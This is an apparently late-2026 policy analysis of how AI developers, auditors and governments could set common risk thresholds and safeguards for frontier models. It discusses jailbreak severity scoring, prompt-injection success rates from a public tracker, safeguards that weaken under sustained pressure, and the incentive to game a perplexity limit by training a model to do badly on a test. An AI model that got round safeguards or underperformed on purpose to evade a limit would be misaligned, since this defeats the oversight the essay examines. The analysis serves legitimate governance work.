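Other companies may be slower to follow. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations but has not named an alternative measure. He thinks securities law may prevent Anthropic from publishing its scores until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends. He would at first accept scores that outsiders can't compare across companies, because each company's own curve would still show whether its progress was speeding up. But such scores would not be enough to enforce a common limit.

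Suppose developers agreed not to go below 0.70 but each chose its own test text. Developers normally want a low perplexity because it means a better model, but the limit would give them a reason to seek a high one, which they could get by testing on text that is hard to predict. To prevent this, they would need to use the same text and units, and someone would have to keep the text secret so that nobody could train a model to do badly on it.

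## Who sets a common threshold, which safeguards follow and who checks

If developers agreed on a secret text and a single unit, they would all know when a model had reached a limit, but they could still respond very unequally. Suppose Ash and Birch, the two invented developers, both accept that their models have crossed the same cyber threshold, and both promise "vetted access with monitoring". Ash's identity checks let in 2% of impostors, and its monitoring catches 90% of those who go on to misuse the model. Birch's checks let in 20%, and its monitoring catches half. If the two safeguards work independently, the share of would-be attackers who get in and escape notice is

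$$0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.2\% \text{ at Ash}, \qquad 0.20 \times 0.50 = 10\% \text{ at Birch}.$$

Ash and Birch have kept the same promise, but an impostor is fifty times as likely to get away with misusing Birch's model as Ash's. Only Ash meets the 1.5% exposure target that Anterola and colleagues calculated.

Even Ash's figure may be too low. An impostor who can fool the identity checks is probably also better than average at avoiding detection. If Ash's monitoring catches only half of these impostors, the figure rises to 1%. A thief who steals the model weights avoids both the identity checks and the monitoring.

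In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, testers attacked four developers' models in the same way and found that the cost of breaking the safeguards varied more than a hundredfold. The four companies may not have declared the same threshold, so this is evidence that their safeguards differ in strength, but not that they respond differently to the same finding.

A common rule could specify either the safeguards or the result they must achieve. Birch has identity checks and monitoring, so it would pass a rule that required them, but it would fail a rule that allowed no more than 1.5% of attackers to get through. A rule based on results would let each company choose its own methods, but somebody would have to measure the percentage of attackers who got through.

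### What an auditor would have to measure

| Safeguard | What to measure | Why the result may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | How many false applicants get access, and how often thieves take over genuine accounts | A hostile state may be more convincing than the auditor's applicants |
| Monitoring | How much planted misuse it catches, and how quickly staff respond | Planted cases may resemble those the company already looks for |
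| Resistance to misuse | How much time and money skilled testers need to get forbidden help | Testers who find nothing may have stopped too soon |
| Security of model weights | Who can reach the weights, and how far a hired team of attackers gets | No hired team has the resources of the strongest states |

The auditor needs a large enough sample. If 100 false applicants apply and the company rejects them all, the true share getting in could still be about 3%. Showing that the share is below 1.5% would take about 200 rejections in a row.

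Auditors also have to specify how much effort goes into testing safeguards, much as a capability test has to specify the token budget. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker of model safety in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. A short test could therefore make weak safeguards look as good as strong ones.

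The tracker also shows that outsiders can already run some of the same safeguard tests on different developers' models. One covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open-weight Nvidia model 94.3% of the time.

Outsiders can't test monitoring or weight security without the company's help. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has fully delivered it, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. The Future of Life Institute found that safety frameworks sometimes leave unclear who has the authority to make decisions, so an evaluator who finds a problem may not know who has to act on it.

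### How severity scores worked for software flaws

Software security has had a common score for about two decades. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. Assessors answer standard questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network and how much data the attacker could read or change. A published formula turns their answers into a score. Flaws that score from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", and those that score 9.0 or more are "critical".

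CVSS doesn't require anyone to fix a flaw. One company might fix every flaw rated high within a month, while another fixes only those rated critical and takes three months. The companies agree on the score but act differently, as Ash and Birch do when they share a test but have private thresholds.

Some regimes require a specific response based on the score. Companies that take card payments often have to pass an external scan of their systems every three months. A company generally fails if the scan finds even one flaw that scores 4.0 or more, and it must then fix the flaw and scan again. In 2019 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered civilian federal agencies to fix critical flaws on internet-facing systems within 15 days and high ones within 30.

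But severity was a poor guide to which flaws attackers would use. Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci, in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), found that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score was no better than choosing flaws at random. In 2021 CISA added known exploitation as a trigger. It began listing flaws that attackers were already exploiting and gave agencies two weeks by default to fix the newer ones, whatever their scores.

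The security company Bitsight reported in 2024 that organizations fixed flaws on this list about three and a half times as fast as other flaws. Part of that difference must come from alarm at the news that attackers were using the listed flaws. Bitsight also found that federal agencies, which were legally bound by the deadlines, were more likely to meet them than organizations that weren't. This is better evidence that the required response helped, but it doesn't amount to an experiment because federal agencies differ from other organizations in many other ways.

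A hazard benchmark is closer to a severity score than to CISA's list, because it measures what a model could do rather than what attackers are doing with it. The history of CVSS suggests that a required response can change behavior, and that regulators should expect to revise what triggers it. For AI, they can't simply wait for evidence of attacks, as CISA can with software flaws, because by the time anyone knew that attackers were using a model to make a biological weapon, it could be too late to act.

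Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also draws lessons from two later systems. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization uses a series of questions to help an organization choose an action, such as watching the flaw or fixing it at once. Two organizations can get different answers for the same flaw if it matters more to one of them. AI developers could use a similar method to connect a test result to different safeguards for vetted access, public access and open weights.

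### A common scale for jailbreaks

The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a version of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for AI. It had earlier acknowledged in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting cyber thresholds and developing safeguards could both be difficult. In November 2026 it published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Jailbreaks are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards.

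Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four ratings, each from 0 to 3.

- **Capability gain** is how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with other tools. A 3 means the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards.
- **Capability scope** is how many kinds of cyberattack it works for.
- **Ease of deployment** is how little skill and human effort it takes to use.
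- **Ease of discovery** is how easily an attacker could find it.

The first two ratings measure severity, and the other two measure likelihood. The four ratings combine into a final rating from low to critical, and the capability gain rating limits how much the others can change the result. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar scale when it restored access to its Claude Fable 5 model at the start of July. Tom's Hardware found the two documents strikingly similar but couldn't confirm that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, had helped write the new one.

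If developers adopt the scale, they could describe the same weakness in the same terms, which they can't reliably do now. But the scale rates one jailbreak at a time. A developer that reports three critical jailbreaks may have weaker safeguards than a rival that reports none, or it may have searched harder. To compare their safeguards, testers would have to search both models for jailbreaks with the same effort.

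The rating can also fall when the safeguard hasn't improved. Suppose a jailbreak of Ash's model is rated 3 for capability gain because it gives attackers help they can't get elsewhere. Birch then releases an equally capable model with almost no safeguards. Attackers can now get the same help from Birch's model, so the rating for Ash's jailbreak drops to 0. This is the "risk creep" that the Forum warned about in capability thresholds. The Forum does say that a jailbreak rated 0 should still be handled through ordinary security practices.

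Like CVSS, the scale would be more useful if developers agreed on how to respond to its ratings, such as how quickly to block a critical jailbreak or when to suspend the model until they can block it.

### What the laws leave to developers

California's SB 53 lets large developers set their own thresholds but requires them to follow the frameworks they publish. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can enforce the framework, but the law doesn't require the framework to be strict.

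The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrower than its limits of 50 people and $1 billion suggest. The harm has to come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful human oversight. An attack by a ransomware gang that closely directs a model would seem to fall outside the definition, however much damage it does.

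Companies can write a separate document to comply with the law. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a Frontier Governance Framework, which applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to specific regulatory obligations. There may be good legal reasons for the separation, but outsiders have to find out which promises a regulator can enforce.

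New York came closer to setting a threshold for action in law. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. After negotiations with the governor, the final version dropped this ban and followed California in letting developers set their own thresholds. They must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

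Illinois added outside audits with SB 315. Audits can show whether a company followed its framework and whether its safeguards work as described. But an auditor who checks a company against its own thresholds will pass both Ash, which acts at 30, and Birch, which acts at 50.

In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice also define their own risk tiers. They must justify the level of risk they accept, include a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework based mainly on the code, with example language and placeholder sections for a company to fill in. The placeholders give a fair idea of how much the code leaves for companies to decide.

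The EU differs from the American states in who can overrule the developer. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to reduce a serious systemic risk, and can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market. In principle it could reject a lax threshold. But it would have to do this one company at a time, and the Act contains no common capability threshold.

### A government threshold that outsiders can't inspect

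The United States has a common threshold for cyber capability, but it is secret. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have reached it, after consulting other officials.

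The order then provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps select. The order doesn't say which safeguards a covered model needs, and it rules out using this section to create a mandatory license or other permission for new models. So the government would apply the same threshold to every developer that takes part, but reaching it leads to a review and not to any particular safeguard.

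An administration official confirmed in early August that the framework was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

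The US government intervened without waiting for the framework. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a process that seems to have run informally in June and July, without published criteria or timelines. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks, and Anthropic had to shut down its most advanced models for nineteen days.

The Anthropic shutdown, the government's strongest action of the summer, came from an export-control order, a compulsory power separate from its voluntary framework. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the restrictions began on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, and the company restored access on 1 July. Developers that want to avoid the same treatment have no published threshold to stay below.

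Keeping the test secret makes sense because a published test could be gamed and its tasks might help attackers. De Mooy accepts this but argues that the government could still publish the threshold. Export-control rules have long published numerical thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor, while officials keep their assessment methods classified.

The comparison is imperfect because a company can count the bits in an encryption key itself, but it couldn't check its model against a published pass mark of 60 on a secret cyber test it couldn't take. De Mooy also suggests a more practical approach, a public screen based on computing power or capability that shows developers whether to expect a review. The Last Ones could serve as one such screen, with the classified tests reserved for the decision itself.

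The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers could decline to take part, or the agencies could write criteria so narrow that they cover few models. Because the criteria are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether they are that narrow.

### Who else might set the threshold

Company leaders and the White House have proposed several alternatives. All involve testing or reporting, but only some include a trigger for action.

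| Proposal | Trigger | What it would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis's standards body | None specified | Tests up to 30 days before release |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None specified | Internal controls and an outside auditor |
| OpenAI's standards paper, September 2026 | None specified | Common measurements |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | An imminent risk to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | A judge could halt the model |
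| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Capability levels set by an agency | Regulators could block training or release |
| OpenAI's shared limits, November 2026 | Limits on overall capability, with no figures yet | Developers would have to show adequate safeguards |

#### Proposals for tests and reporting

Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a US-led body to test models for cyber and biological dangers and for attempts to get around safety measures. According to Business Standard, developers would take part voluntarily at first, though he suggested this could become mandatory. The body would update its tests every quarter. It would cover open and closed models from any country and exempt less advanced models from startups and universities.

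Quarterly updates would keep the tests from becoming too easy, but they would make a fixed pass mark harder to maintain. If the body replaced a third of its tasks with harder ones, a score of 40 in June would no longer mean the same as a 40 in March. The body would have to reset the mark after each update or, like AISI, keep some results comparable over time.

Six technology company chiefs signed the White House accord with Trump. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord gives each company someone to check its conduct but sets no common threshold for action. According to InfoCom, Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that just one company breaking its voluntary promises would be enough to endanger the public.

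OpenAI has asked for legal requirements in addition to the common measurements it proposed in its standards paper. In September, the company's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national rules based on capability. Such rules would need a capability level at which they start to apply.

OpenAI had already made a policy proposal in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that policymakers would still have to do most of the work of defining the thresholds and building the institutions to assess models against them. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal couldn't block a release. OpenAI later suggested shared limits based on perplexity, which would add a trigger, but InfoCom notes that this leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

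#### Anthropic's three versions

Anthropic's legislative proposals have become more specific since June 2026, when it published its Advanced AI Framework alongside Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The framework would let a government agency block models that pose an unacceptable risk. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover developers that train a model with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. These figures determine which companies have to comply, not which models are dangerous. Anthropic wants to review them every year and eventually replace the computing criterion with one based on capability.

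In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could halt a model only to prevent a foreseeable disaster in the near future that would kill or seriously hurt more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

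This is the only proposal in the table with numbers in its trigger, but they describe the size of the harm, not its likelihood. Suppose assessors think a model has a 2% chance of contributing to a $5 billion attack within a year. One judge might call that a foreseeable risk of more than $1 billion in damage, while another might consider 2% too low to halt a product that millions of people use. A hazard benchmark could inform the estimate, but the judge would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

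The trigger is also very high. A legal power to stop a model in an emergency doesn't determine which safeguards the model needs before then, so Ash and Birch could keep choosing their own until one of their models became an imminent danger. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives.

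Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator hoping for a second contract would still have a reason to be lenient. Having the department assign evaluators to companies would be safer.

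Amodei's five principles of 30 November, set out in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), would do more to set a trigger. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies. Much more capable models would be subject to a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, which the authorities could extend.

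The fifth principle is closest to a common threshold with a required response. If a model reached a set capability level and its developer did not meet the matching safety and security standards, the authorities could stop the model's training or deployment. A qualified agency would set the levels, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, and Amodei proposed none himself. He prefers this approach to a cap on computing power.

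Leaving the figures to an agency is sensible because it can revise them faster than a legislature can amend a law, but doing so postpones the hardest work. The agency would have to choose the tests, decide which scores are dangerous, define "much more capable" for the waiting period, and write a safeguard standard strict enough to distinguish Ash's identity checks from Birch's. Mowshowitz supports mandatory testing and audits but doubts they would have much effect without answers to questions like these.

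#### State and federal rules

Amodei's principles treat federal law mainly as a floor, but the October draft would have overridden some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If federal law set a common threshold of 45 as a floor, California could still require action at 30. If it overrode state thresholds, 45 would be the strictest level any American government could require.

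A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further than any of these proposals and ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A ban would remove the argument over which safeguards are strong enough, but someone would still have to decide at what level a model becomes too powerful and how to test for it.

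Congress had not passed a federal AI law when Anthropic's draft became public in October. Democrats won both houses in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think that the Democrats' approach to AI is still unclear and that the states may move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If several states set their own thresholds, a developer that sells one model nationwide would probably have to follow the strictest.
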